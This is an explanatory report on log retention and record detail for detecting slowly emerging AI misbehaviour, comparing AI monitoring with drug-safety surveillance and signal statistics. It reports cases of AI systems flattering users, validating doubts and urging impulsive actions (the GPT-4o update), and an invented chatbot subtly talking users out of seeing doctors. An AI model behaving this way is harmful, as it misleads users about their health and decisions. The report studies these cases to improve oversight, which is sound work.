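# Log retention and detail needed to detect slowly emerging AI misbehaviour

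## Why some AI misbehaviour becomes visible only after months

Companies that run AI chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) keep interaction records. Each record covers one exchange and contains the inputs, the outputs, any actions taken and the data describing them. Companies delete many of these records on a schedule because storage costs money and the records contain private information. Deletion does little damage when somebody notices misbehaviour at once. But some harmful behaviour shows up only as scattered incidents that nobody connects for months, and by then the records that could explain it may be gone.

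In an invented case, a company updates its chatbot in January. When users described a symptom that a doctor should look at, the old version talked them out of an appointment in about 4 of every 1,000 conversations. The new version does so in 6. It does this by saying that a mole like theirs is usually nothing, or that a cough can take weeks to clear, never by telling anyone to avoid doctors. Such statements are often true, and a reviewer who read any one of these replies would probably pass it. One user, reassured about a mole in January, learns in April that it is a melanoma. In August, a dermatologist who has heard the same story from several patients writes to the company. By then the company has replaced the model twice. It also deletes the text of conversations after 30 days, as some real providers do by default, so it can look up how many people used the chatbot that winter but can't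 check what the chatbot told them.

Those seven months consist of two delays. Onset delay is the time between exposure (contact with the suspected cause, here the updated model) and the first visible harm, which was three months for the user with the mole. Recognition delay is the time between the first visible harm and someone suspecting its cause, which was another four months. The retention period, the time between a record's creation and its deletion, must be longer than both delays combined for anyone to be able to read the conversation that caused the harm. Thirty days was shorter than even the onset delay. If the behaviour had persisted in the model running in July, recent records would still have shown it in August, but not when it began or how many people it had reached.

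### Four reasons for late discovery

Some misbehaviour is so rare that testing before release is likely to miss it. If a model does something once in 100,000 conversations, a tester who runs 10,000 of them has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, while a service with ten million conversations a day produces about a hundred cases. Testing before release is finite by design, as *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) points out, and cannot anticipate everything that real users will bring out. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, holds that the most serious risks of advanced systems often emerge only after release. Collecting more data makes rare behaviour easier to find, provided that someone goes through it. Keeping logs for longer also helps because cases accumulate, but this is slower and works only while the same model stays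 in use.

Behaviour can also be common and still escape notice, because each user or session contains only a little of it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless example. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors more and more often, but a single mention in an answer bothered nobody. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when complaints about an overfamiliar tone led it to check for verbal tics and a safety researcher asked it to include the creature words. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the GPT-5.1 launch, which did not look especially alarming at the time. Only some months later, with GPT-5.4, did a second analysis connect the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose training had rewarded creature metaphors. That personality accounted for 2.5% of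 ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. By then the habit had spread to conversations without the personality, and GPT-5.5 had already started training.

OpenAI detected the misbehaviour by comparing the periods before and after the launch, and by comparing groups of users. More text of the same kind would not have helped much, because these comparisons require a denominator (the total number of uses or users against which one counts incidents) and a record of the settings behind each response.

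Some harms emerge only across one person's successive sessions. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), on AI in healthcare, observes that monitoring concentrates on acute dangers, above all suicide and self-harm, while many other psychological harms do not reduce to any single response or conversation. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) lists dependency among the harms that accumulate, and warns that overall averages hide them because a jump in session length may mean healthy interest among adults and unhealthy attachment among adolescents. To detect such harms, a provider has to keep records for as long as the harms take to develop and be able to tell which records belong to the same person.

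Other harms follow the conversation by weeks or months, as in the melanoma case. Longer retention directly addresses this delay, but it supplies only half of what an investigator needs, because the AI provider holds the conversation and a hospital holds the diagnosis. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) favours extending monitoring to users' health outcomes, and names data siloed in separate organisations as an obstacle. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, argue that providers may be unable to detect some incidents with diffuse effects, so that discovery depends entirely on reports from the people affected. They cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were service faults, which a monitor is far more likely to catch than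 a late diagnosis, so the share reported by humans is presumably higher for slow harms.

The last reason is that nobody has yet defined the behaviour as a problem. Collecting more data or keeping it longer doesn't fix this, because nobody is checking the records for that behaviour. Old records do allow a retrospective review, which searches for a behaviour that nobody had in mind when the provider made them. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI concedes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had discussed this risk for some time but had no deployment test tracking it. Its other tests looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, although some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and knew by Sunday that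 something was wrong. It found out quickly because the change was strong and reached everyone at once. A much weaker change could have passed the same tests and drawn too few complaints for anyone to investigate.

### What a provider can store

The fullest kind of record is the text: the user's prompts, the model's replies, the system prompt (standing instructions the company places before every conversation), and any reasoning the model writes before it answers. For an agent, the text records only part of what happened. If an agent cancels someone's medical appointment, the chat may say only "Done", and only a log of its actions will show which tool it called, with what input, and what came back. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers store the inputs and outputs of every component of an agent separately, because the fault may lie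 in a filter or connecting code rather than in the model.

Metadata describe an exchange without repeating its text. They include the time, location, model version, and codes that stand in for the user and session. A derived label is a score or category that a program computes from a conversation and stores separately from the text. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used an automatic classifier in a 2026 analysis of people seeking personal guidance, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. The classifier detected sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Totals are counts, such as conversations per day or thumbs-down ratings per week.

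A provider can produce labels from text and totals from labels, but it cannot reconstruct the text from the labels or the labels from the totals. A label also records only what the labelling program was set to look for at the time. Suppose the company in the invented case had scored every January conversation for sycophancy and then deleted the text. In August, it would have had no way to check whether those scores rise when a chatbot talks people out of seeing a doctor.

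For each of these kinds of data, a provider also chooses the granularity and linkage of its records. Granularity is how much detail a record holds and whether the provider keeps it per message, conversation, user or account, or only as a total. Linkage is the ability to tell that separate records belong to the same user, account, task or model version. A provider that keeps the full text of every conversation but removes the identifiers could not see that forty of them came from one increasingly isolated person. With session times linked to an account, it could see that this person spends five hours a day with the chatbot, even if it kept no text.

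Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for an initial period and extending it when an investigation needs more time. They would also allow longer periods for agents that do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions. Under zero data retention, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered to approved customers, the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. Ezell and colleagues accept that a thorough investigation may then be impossible. Stored logs also don't help investigators who aren't allowed to open them. When Anthropic investigated complaints in 2025 that answers were getting worse, its privacy controls limited when engineers could look at users' conversations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

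### The comparison with drug safety

Medicine has dealt with late-appearing harms for decades through pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects after they reach the market. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates this work in the European Union, explains on its *Pharmacovigilance* page that trials before approval cover fairly few, carefully selected patients for a limited time. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) reports that the median number of people who had taken a medicine before its approval was 1,708, among medicines the EU approved from 2000 to 2010, excluding those for rare diseases. Under the international guideline for drugs meant for long-term use, only 300 patients need to be treated for six months and 100 for a year. A trial would need 117,697 people in each of its two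 groups to detect a doubling of a harm that normally affects 1 person in 5,000.

Drug regulators therefore keep monitoring medicines after approval. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects to shared databases, and regulators also draw on health records and prescription data. They look for a signal, meaning information that suggests a new or changed link between an exposure and a harm and is strong enough to investigate. According to the European Medicines Agency, some side effects appear only after tens or hundreds of thousands of people have used a medicine. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010. For 32% of them, the agency later issued a new safety warning or the drug left the market over safety, and the first such event came a median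 of 4.2 years after approval. Duijnhoven and colleagues note that voluntary reports can reveal rare effects but not common illnesses that take a long time to develop, since someone has to notice an effect before reporting it. The reports also don't show how many people took a drug, so regulators can't tell from them alone whether thirty strokes among its users is many or few.

AI resembles drugs in some ways, but the comparison is weak in several places. A drug normally stays the same substance for as long as it is sold, whereas OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If a chatbot's first warning took 4.2 years to arrive, the chatbot would have changed many times by then. The model's version number also doesn't fully identify what a user was exposed to. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent in spring 2026 to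 three changes, made within six weeks, that left the model itself unaltered: a lower default setting for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning in resumed sessions, and an instruction to write less. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first found hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in user feedback.

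One kind of AI misbehaviour can take many forms, which makes it harder to count than something like liver damage, which shows in a blood test. An AI can discourage someone from seeing a doctor by cheerfully reassuring them, listing many home remedies, or not mentioning doctors at all, and whoever counts the cases has to decide which of these to include. Automatic counting does not remove this difficulty. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* used both a language model and trained classifiers to find replies in which an AI writes as if it had a body, and the language model flagged substantially more of them. Many of the extra cases were stage directions in role-play, which the classifiers' training data had left out. A related open question, according to Sidhu and colleagues, is whether one failure that harms many people counts as one incident or many.

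If a chatbot is compared to a drug, the dose is a conversation that the user helps to write. Two people who used the same chatbot on the same day may have received quite different replies, and someone already inclined to avoid doctors may well draw out more replies that discourage seeing one. This makes it hard to say how much of a later harm the chatbot caused. An AI provider can record exposure better than a drug regulator can, because it can store each conversation word for word and count everyone who had one. But it seldom learns what happened to those users afterwards, whereas reports of drug side effects start with what happened to the patient. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsolved problem how to link data on where models are in use, how people use them and what effects follow.

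## How delayed drug harms were discovered, and from which records

Drug researchers have long had to link an exposure in one set of records to an illness in another, and they usually work backwards from the illness. In a case-control study, they start with people who have a disease (the cases), choose similar people without it (the controls), and compare how many in each group took the suspected drug. In a cohort study, they start with people who took the drug and people who didn't, and count how many in each group fall ill. A case-control study needs far fewer people when the disease is rare, but only a cohort study directly shows how likely the disease is among those who took the drug. Both require researchers to establish what people took before anyone suspected it of doing harm.

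### Diethylstilbestrol

Doctors gave diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen first made in 1938, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages and other complications. Four clinical trials in the early 1950s produced no evidence that it worked, according to *Adverse Outcomes in Women Exposed to Diethylstilbestrol* (2011), and prescriptions declined but did not stop.

Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston treated seven young women for a vaginal cancer that the hospital had never recorded in anyone under 50. According to the epidemiologist Dick Clapp, one patient mentioned that her mother had taken DES while pregnant with her, and the doctors began asking the other patients whether their mothers had too.

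Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, tested the suspicion with a case-control study. They added an eighth patient from elsewhere and matched each patient with four women without the cancer who were born in the same hospital within five days of her. They then interviewed all 40 women's mothers about drugs, smoking, X-rays, bleeding and earlier miscarriages. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, and none of the 32 control mothers had. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, each mother who took it would have had a one in five chance of being the patient's mother in her matched group, so the chance of all seven being patients' mothers would be (1/5)⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acted against the use of DES in pregnancy the same year.

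The patients were between 15 and 22 when doctors diagnosed the cancer, so the onset delay was roughly two decades. The recognition delay was at most five years, from the hospital's first case in 1966 to publication in 1971. It was short because the cancer was almost unknown at that age, so even a handful of cases in one hospital looked strange.

In 1971, the evidence of exposure to DES came from the mothers' memories rather than from records. A woman may remember a drug she took in a troubled pregnancy, but the mother of a sick daughter has more reason to search her memory than the mother of a healthy one, which can create a false difference between cases and controls. Mothers also forget what they took. A registry later collected 91 cancers of this type and obtained pregnancy histories from 66 of the mothers. Of these, 49 had received DES or a related drug, eight had received neither, and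 nine had received drugs that nobody could identify.

The comparison group in the 1971 study came from old birth records. If the maternity hospitals had destroyed their records from 1946 to 1951, the doctors would still have had eight patients and a suspicion, but they would have struggled to find 32 suitable controls. Hospital records also gave a first idea of the size of the risk. A case-control study can show that a drug is strongly linked to a disease without showing that most people who took the drug will be fine. Boston Lying-In Hospital had treated 675 patients with DES, and Herbst and colleagues found only one case of the cancer in its records for the relevant birth years.

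Later research relied much more heavily on records. *Exposure to Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals and Risk of Breast Cancer* lists five large groups of exposed people that researchers later followed. One group came from a trial at the University of Chicago in 1951–52 that tested whether DES worked. In 1978, other researchers studied breast cancer in 693 of the mothers who had taken part. Another team used prenatal records to identify men whose mothers had taken DES, and was still sending those men questionnaires in 2001.

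When nobody has records of which individuals were exposed to a drug, researchers can still make a much cruder comparison between generations. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) used cancer registries to compare women born from 1947 to 1971, when doctors were prescribing DES, with women born earlier, and found higher rates in the DES-era group. But most of those women's mothers never took the drug, which dilutes any effect, and other changes between the generations could also have affected the rates. An AI provider that kept only the dates on which each model was running would be limited to a similarly crude comparison.

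### Rofecoxib

Regulators in the United States and Europe approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, in 1999, and more than 80 million people took it. The drug increased the risk of heart attacks, but individual cases could not reveal this because heart attacks are already common in older people.

The first warning came from VIGOR, a trial in which Merck gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen, to see which did less damage to the gut. Rofecoxib did less, but 0.5% of the patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The investigators favoured the second explanation. In 2002, other researchers reanalysed the trial's data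 in FDA reports, including some that the published paper had left out, and found a statistically significant excess of serious cardiovascular events, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

A second trial, APPROVe, settled the question, although it was designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon, this time against a placebo. Among its 2,586 patients, 45 on rofecoxib and 25 on placebo had cardiovascular events. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, two years and five months after a warning was added to its label, according to the dates in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018).

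Meanwhile, Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, had been studying the same question in the files of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian organisation that both insures and treats its members. Among nearly 1.4 million members who had filled a prescription for this class of painkiller between 1999 and 2001, they found 8,143 cases of heart attack or sudden cardiac death and matched them with 31,496 controls. This design is called a nested case-control study because both groups come from a defined cohort. It produces an odds ratio, which compares the odds that a case had taken the drug with the odds that a control had. For rare harms, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks. Rofecoxib had an odds ratio of 1.59 overall and 3.58 at high doses, compared with celecoxib, the most common alternative.

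The high-dose figure is based on only ten cases and eight controls, and its 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) runs from 1.27 to 10.11. For ordinary doses the ratio was 1.47, with an interval that just includes 1, the value for no difference. The study also compared people taking naproxen with people who had stopped taking such painkillers, which VIGOR could not do. Those taking naproxen had slightly more heart trouble, so there was no sign of the protection that the VIGOR investigators had proposed.

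The researchers using the Kaiser records first sorted patients into high and standard doses by tablet strength. When they read the full prescription histories, they noticed that some patients with 25 mg tablets were taking two a day and some with 50 mg tablets were taking half of one. A panel that didn't know who had had a heart attack then reviewed every rofecoxib patient's prescriptions and corrected the categories. If Kaiser had stored only a dose category, the panel couldn't have corrected the errors. The files also lacked information on smoking, aspirin and family history, so the researchers telephoned a sample of controls, 817 of whom answered. They could do this only because the records identified people they could still reach.

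The onset delay was short: patients on standard doses who had a heart attack had been taking rofecoxib for an average of 113 days. Suspicion also arose quickly, since Merck submitted VIGOR to the FDA in June 2000, about a year after launch. Most of the time before the withdrawal was spent arguing about whether the suspicion was right. Records therefore need to last beyond the recognition delay, until someone has tested the suspected explanation and the alternatives. If Kaiser had deleted prescription records after two years, all of the 1999–2001 data would have been gone by the time Merck withdrew the drug. The withdrawal would probably have happened anyway, because APPROVe didn't depend on those records.

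*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether routine records could have settled the argument sooner. It used British general practitioners' records from 1999 to 2004 and repeated the analysis as if one, two, three, four or five years had passed since launch. A nested case-control study gave a clear result after three years. The estimated increase in risk was almost the same after two years (48%) as after three (46%), but at two years there were too few cases to rule out chance.

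A second method, the case-crossover design, gave a clear result after two years. It uses only people who fell ill, and compares each person's exposure in the three months before the event with their exposure in earlier three-month periods. This removes the effect of most differences between patients, such as genes or long-standing habits, but not age. The method needs records that belong to one identifiable person and cover at least most of a year. It also exaggerates the risk while a drug's sales are rising, because more people will be taking the drug in the later period whether or not it harms them. This may partly explain why the risk estimate was nearly 4 after two years but 1.83 over the whole period.

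These researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for. Without that knowledge, a regulator in 2001 would have had to pick rofecoxib out from thousands of combinations of drugs and illnesses, many of which look alarming by chance. But the VIGOR result had already suggested which drug and harm to check, so a regulator could realistically have searched British records for them in 2001 or 2002.

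### Benfluorex

Benfluorex, sold in France as Mediator, went on the market in 1976 for overweight people with diabetes and for people with abnormal blood fats. It is a chemical relative of fenfluramine, an appetite suppressant that manufacturers withdrew in 1997 after doctors linked it to damaged heart valves. Benfluorex stayed on sale for another twelve years. Two reports, published in 2003 and 2006, each described a patient with valve disease who had taken benfluorex.

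Frachon, Etienne and colleagues (2010), in *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease*, searched the computerised discharge codes of the university hospital in Brest and found 682 patients admitted since 2003 with a leaking mitral valve in the heart. They were looking for leaks with no known cause, but no code existed for these, so a research nurse read through medical histories, heart scans and surgical reports, and two doctors reviewed the unclear cases. They found 27 unexplained cases and could not classify 19 of the 682 patients for lack of information.

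The researchers chose 54 patients whose leaking valves had a known cause as controls. Nurses who didn't know which group a patient belonged to telephoned the patients and their family doctors, and asked the doctors to check their files. Nineteen of the 27 cases had taken benfluorex, against three of the 54 controls. The odds of exposure were 19 to 8 among the cases and 3 to 51 among the controls, an odds ratio of about 40. Adjusting for body weight, diabetes and use of another fenfluramine-type drug reduced the ratio to 17. All three exposed controls had started benfluorex only after their diagnosis.

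Some of the patients had forgotten what they took, and 15 of the 81 had died, so the researchers needed the family doctors' files. In three cases where a doctor disagreed with a patient or relative, they went by the doctor. But even these files often lacked exact dates and doses, so Frachon and colleagues could not test whether people who took more of the drug had worse valves.

The 27 years between benfluorex's launch and the first case report also can't be divided neatly into the time the damage took to develop and the time doctors took to recognise it. *Echocardiographic Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex* reports a later randomised trial in which heart scans showed new valve leakage in 82 patients on benfluorex and 33 on another diabetes drug. Most of the leaks were slight and none caused symptoms, so damage can exist well before a patient has a reason to see a cardiologist.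 The cardiologist may then attribute it to something else. In *Drug-Induced- or Rheumatic- Valvular Heart Disease in Patients Exposed to Benfluorex?*, Le Ven, Alavi and colleagues (2016) point out that the damage resembles the after-effects of rheumatic fever, which many older French patients could have had as children.

Investigators needed hospital charts to separate the unexplained cases in Brest from the rest, and national insurance records to tell how far the problem extended beyond Brest. The insurance database showed that about 300,000 people in France were taking benfluorex each year. Analysts at the national health insurer also ran a cohort study of about a million people with diabetes, using reimbursement and hospital records. Those who had taken benfluorex were roughly three times as likely as the others to enter hospital with a leaking valve over the next two years. The French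 authorities withdrew the drug in November 2009.

### What the discoveries had in common

Nobody created these records to look for the harm they eventually revealed. Maternity hospitals documented births and treatment, Kaiser logged prescriptions while running a health plan, and French doctors took notes to help them treat the same patients later. The records also still existed when they were needed to investigate the harm, a few years later for rofecoxib and decades later for the DES trial files. This was partly luck, since a prescription record is no longer needed for its original purpose once the patient has the tablets and the insurer has paid.

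The researchers could also link each exposure to a particular person's later health. Kaiser could do this because the same organisation filled the prescriptions and treated the heart attacks. Denmark does it with a personal number that every citizen has had since 1968. *Prescriptions for selective cyclooxygenase-2 inhibitors, non-selective non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* describes how researchers use the number to match prescriptions with hospital records from separate registries. For DES, doctors had to link a mother's exposure to her daughter's health, and in 1971 they did so by asking about the exposure.

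The case-control studies used very few of the available records. Herbst and colleagues interviewed 40 mothers, and the Brest team asked about 81 patients. But nobody in 1950 could have known which eight babies would develop cancer, so nobody could have kept only the birth records that would later be useful. A case-control study therefore reduces investigators' work much more than it reduces the amount of data that must be stored beforehand.

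### How long drug harms usually take to find

All three examples are successes, which seriously weakens them as evidence for long retention. If a hospital destroyed the only records that could have exposed a harmful drug, the drug would not appear in a list of famous discoveries. The examples might also be unusual in how long discovery took.

Broader surveys help with the second problem. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers drugs that at least one country took off the market for safety reasons, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. The table gives the median length of each interval in years, with the range for the middle half of the drugs in brackets.

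| Interval | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first published report of the harm | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

For 31% of the drugs launched after 1960, at least five years passed before the first report. Reports came faster for newer drugs, which Onakpoya and colleagues attribute largely to better monitoring. But some of the improvement must be an artefact, because a drug launched in 2005 could not show a delay of 20 years in a survey that ended in 2014.

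Other measures give different figures because they count different events. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified* reports that, in the cases it covers, the first publication on a very serious reaction came a median of 7.5 years after US approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports a median of 2.2 years to a first safety action for new cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on limited evidence. The 4.2 years that Downing and colleagues found for new drugs in general lies between the two. Warnings can also keep accumulating after the first one. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* reports that the average number of warnings on the labels of 37 targeted cancer drugs rose from 5.1 at approval to 8.5 ten years later.

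None of these figures translates directly into a retention period. A drug may harm people within a week of their first dose and still escape notice for ten years because the harm is rare. In that case investigators can study recent patients, and records from the launch year add little. They need old records when the illness takes years to develop, as with DES, or when the product has since changed. Drugs rarely change after launch, but AI models usually do, so even a short delay in discovering harm can hamper an investigation of a chatbot more than a longer delay would hamper one of a drug.

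The surveys also contain some evidence that detecting a drug's harms often didn't require large collections of records, such as databases of millions of prescriptions. In 71% of the withdrawals, the best evidence available beforehand was case reports, in which a doctor describes something noticed in one patient or a few. That share fell from 85% among drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% among those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the last group contains only 26 drugs.

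Early warnings of this kind depend on people reporting side effects. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the side effects researchers detected with those reported to the authorities. According to *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, the median share that went unreported was 94%, so three reports would suggest about fifty cases. The median was 85% in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs.

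Doctors do not always report severe drug reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin comes off in sheets. Over six years, doctors reported 4% of 674 episodes to the national programme. The same review mentions an Australian hospital centre where 71.6% of patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file, so local practice greatly affects reporting.

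More reports do not necessarily lead to more withdrawals. In Canada, reports of drug harms rose from 4,663 a year in 1998 to 41,923 in 2011, while prescriptions only doubled (Lexchin, 2014, *How safe are new drugs?*). The share of newly approved drugs that were eventually withdrawn stayed at about 4%. Lexchin could not tell whether monitoring had failed to improve, or had improved while the checks before approval became looser. The surveys also probably underestimate the delays, because they can include only harms that somebody noticed and recorded.

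### How long the law requires drug companies to keep records

*Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (eCFR, Title 21, section 314.80), the main US reporting rule for prescription drugs, requires companies to keep records of every adverse event they know about for ten years, including raw data and correspondence. The same period applies to every prescription drug under the rule. Reports to the FDA must include much of what an investigator would want, such as the dose, the dates of treatment, the lot number, other medicines, and whether the problem went away when the patient stopped the drug and returned when they resumed it. The reports use a code in place of the patient's name.

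The European Union's Implementing Regulation 520/2012 requires companies to keep safety data and documents on a medicine while it is authorised and for at least ten years afterwards. A company must therefore still have a 1980 report about a drug that is still on sale in 2026, whereas the US rule would have let it discard the report long ago.

Neither period depends on how slowly a drug is likely to do harm, so the same period applies to a headache tablet and a hormone for pregnant women. This matters less for the American rule, because it concerns events that the company already knows about. The harm has already appeared by the time such a record exists, so the ten years need to cover only the time it takes to recognise the cause and act. Judging by the intervals that Onakpoya and colleagues measured between the first report and the first withdrawal, ten years is enough for at least three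 quarters of the drugs launched after 1960. It is too short for at least a quarter of the whole set, for which the interval was 15 years or more.

The larger gap is that these rules cover only reports of harm. A company that obeyed them perfectly would have no list of the people who took its drug without complaint. Herbst, Graham and Frachon all needed information on such people for their controls, and got it from hospitals, an insurer and family doctors.

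For a few products, the law does require a record of exposure, and for much longer. EU rules oblige blood banks and hospitals to keep the data linking each donation to its donor and recipient for at least 30 years. The maker of a gene or cell therapy must keep the data tracing each product from its raw materials to the hospital that used it, for at least 30 years after the product's expiry date. The hospital must be able to link the product to the patient. Here the retention period does seem to be based on how long harm could take to appear, since an infection from donated blood can stay silent for many years and a therapy that alters a patient's DNA could cause cancer long after treatment. The required record is also small. If a hospital learns in 2035 that someone who gave blood in 2010 carried a previously unknown virus, it can look up who received the blood, but it has to find and examine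 those people to learn whether the blood harmed them.

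## Detecting a pattern: comparisons, counts and length of record

Because reports of drug harms come without a count of everyone who took the drug, regulators look for signals by comparing the reports with one another. An AI company can analyse its users' complaints in the same way. It can also calculate the number of complaints per conversation, if it has kept a count of conversations.

### Complaints about AI as a source of signals

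The best-known public collections of AI incidents come mostly from the news. The OECD has used language models to catalogue more than 17,000 incidents from news outlets, and the AI Incident Database holds over 1,600 reports (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *Move Fast and Mend Things*). A typical entry is a news event involving some AI system (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*), so the number of entries shows how often AI incidents made the news rather than how often a particular model misbehaved.

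To detect a pattern, someone has to collect many small reports about one system and analyse them together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau collects complaints about banks, but it passes each one to the bank, which must answer it. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from looking at the complaints as a whole. An AI company is in the same position if its support staff answer every complaint and close the ticket. The staff of VAERS, the US reporting system for vaccines, by contrast, check whether a side effect is reported unusually often with a particular vaccine, and they have discovered several side effects this way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting systems for harmful AI events as a way to monitor models after release.

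People also complain in public, and their posts can raise a suspicion early. Rowe and colleagues used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and identified 575,000 that described harm from AI or distress about it. Some complaints spiked after product changes, while others, such as grief over discontinued AI companions, grew steadily. To test a suspicion, an investigator usually needs to know which version of the model the person used and what it wrote, and only the provider's records are likely to show that.

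### Comparing complaints with other complaints

In disproportionality analysis, a standard method in drug safety, analysts check whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The same method works for the chatbot that talks people out of seeing a doctor. Suppose the company has received 20,000 complaints about version A, 40 of them (0.2%) about this behaviour, and 90,000 complaints about its other versions, 60 of them (about 0.07%) about this behaviour.

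| | Complaints about the behaviour | All other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | a = 40 | b = 19,960 |
| Other versions | c = 60 | d = 89,940 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the behaviour's share of the complaints about version A by its share of the complaints about the other versions:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = (40 / 20,000) ÷ (60 / 90,000) = 3

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds:

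ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d) = (40 / 19,960) ÷ (60 / 89,940) = 3.004

The two ratios nearly agree because the behaviour accounts for few of the complaints. If it made up half of the complaints about version A and a quarter of those about other versions, the PRR would be 2 and the ROR 3.

The information component (IC) compares the 40 complaints with the number we would expect if the behaviour were unrelated to the version. The behaviour accounts for 100 of the 110,000 complaints overall, so we would expect about 18.2 of the 20,000 complaints about version A to concern it.

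IC = log₂[(a + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)] = log₂(40.5 / 18.7) ≈ 1.1

An IC of 0 means as many complaints as expected, 1 means twice as many and 2 means four times as many. Here, version A has a little over twice the expected number. This ratio is lower than the PRR of 3, mainly because the expected number includes version A's own complaints.

The two added halves keep small counts from producing misleadingly large ratios. Suppose the company sorts its complaints into thousands of narrow categories, and one category has a single complaint about version A when the company expected 0.01. The ratio would be 100, but adding the halves reduces it to 1.5 / 0.51, or about 3. A hundred complaints where the company expected one would still give a ratio of 67. Statisticians call this pull towards "no difference" shrinkage. Norén recommends it because ratios with low expected counts fluctuate at random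 and would otherwise produce spurious associations.

Analysts also calculate a 95% interval around each measure. With the formulas in *A Standardized Dataset of a Spontaneous Adverse Event Reporting System*, the PRR for version A has an interval from 2.0 to 4.5, and the lower limit of its IC is about 0.6. For the single complaint in the narrow category, the lower limit of the IC is −2.2, so analysts would not pursue it. Thresholds for a signal vary. *Assessment of pancreatitis associated with tocilizumab use* requires only that the lower limits exceed 1 for the ROR and 0 for the IC, while *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* also requires the PRR and ROR to be at least 3. Version A would meet all of these criteria.

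Even with shrinkage, a company that makes enough comparisons will get many false alarms. *A Standardized Dataset* contains about 6.3 million drug-reaction pairs. If no drug caused any reaction and each lower limit wrongly crossed its threshold 2.5% of the time, there would be about 158,000 false signals. A signal is therefore only a reason to read the reports themselves. Ball and Dal Pan (2022) write in *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* that the FDA receives nearly two million reports a year from industry, and that deciding whether a drug caused a reaction still depends mainly on expert judgement.

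### Dividing by the number of conversations

Version A can have a PRR of 3 even if people complain about the behaviour as often per conversation with version A as with the other versions. Suppose the company's logs show that users had 600 million conversations with version A and 900 million with the others over the same period. The 40 complaints about the behaviour in version A and the 60 in the others would both work out to one per 15 million conversations.

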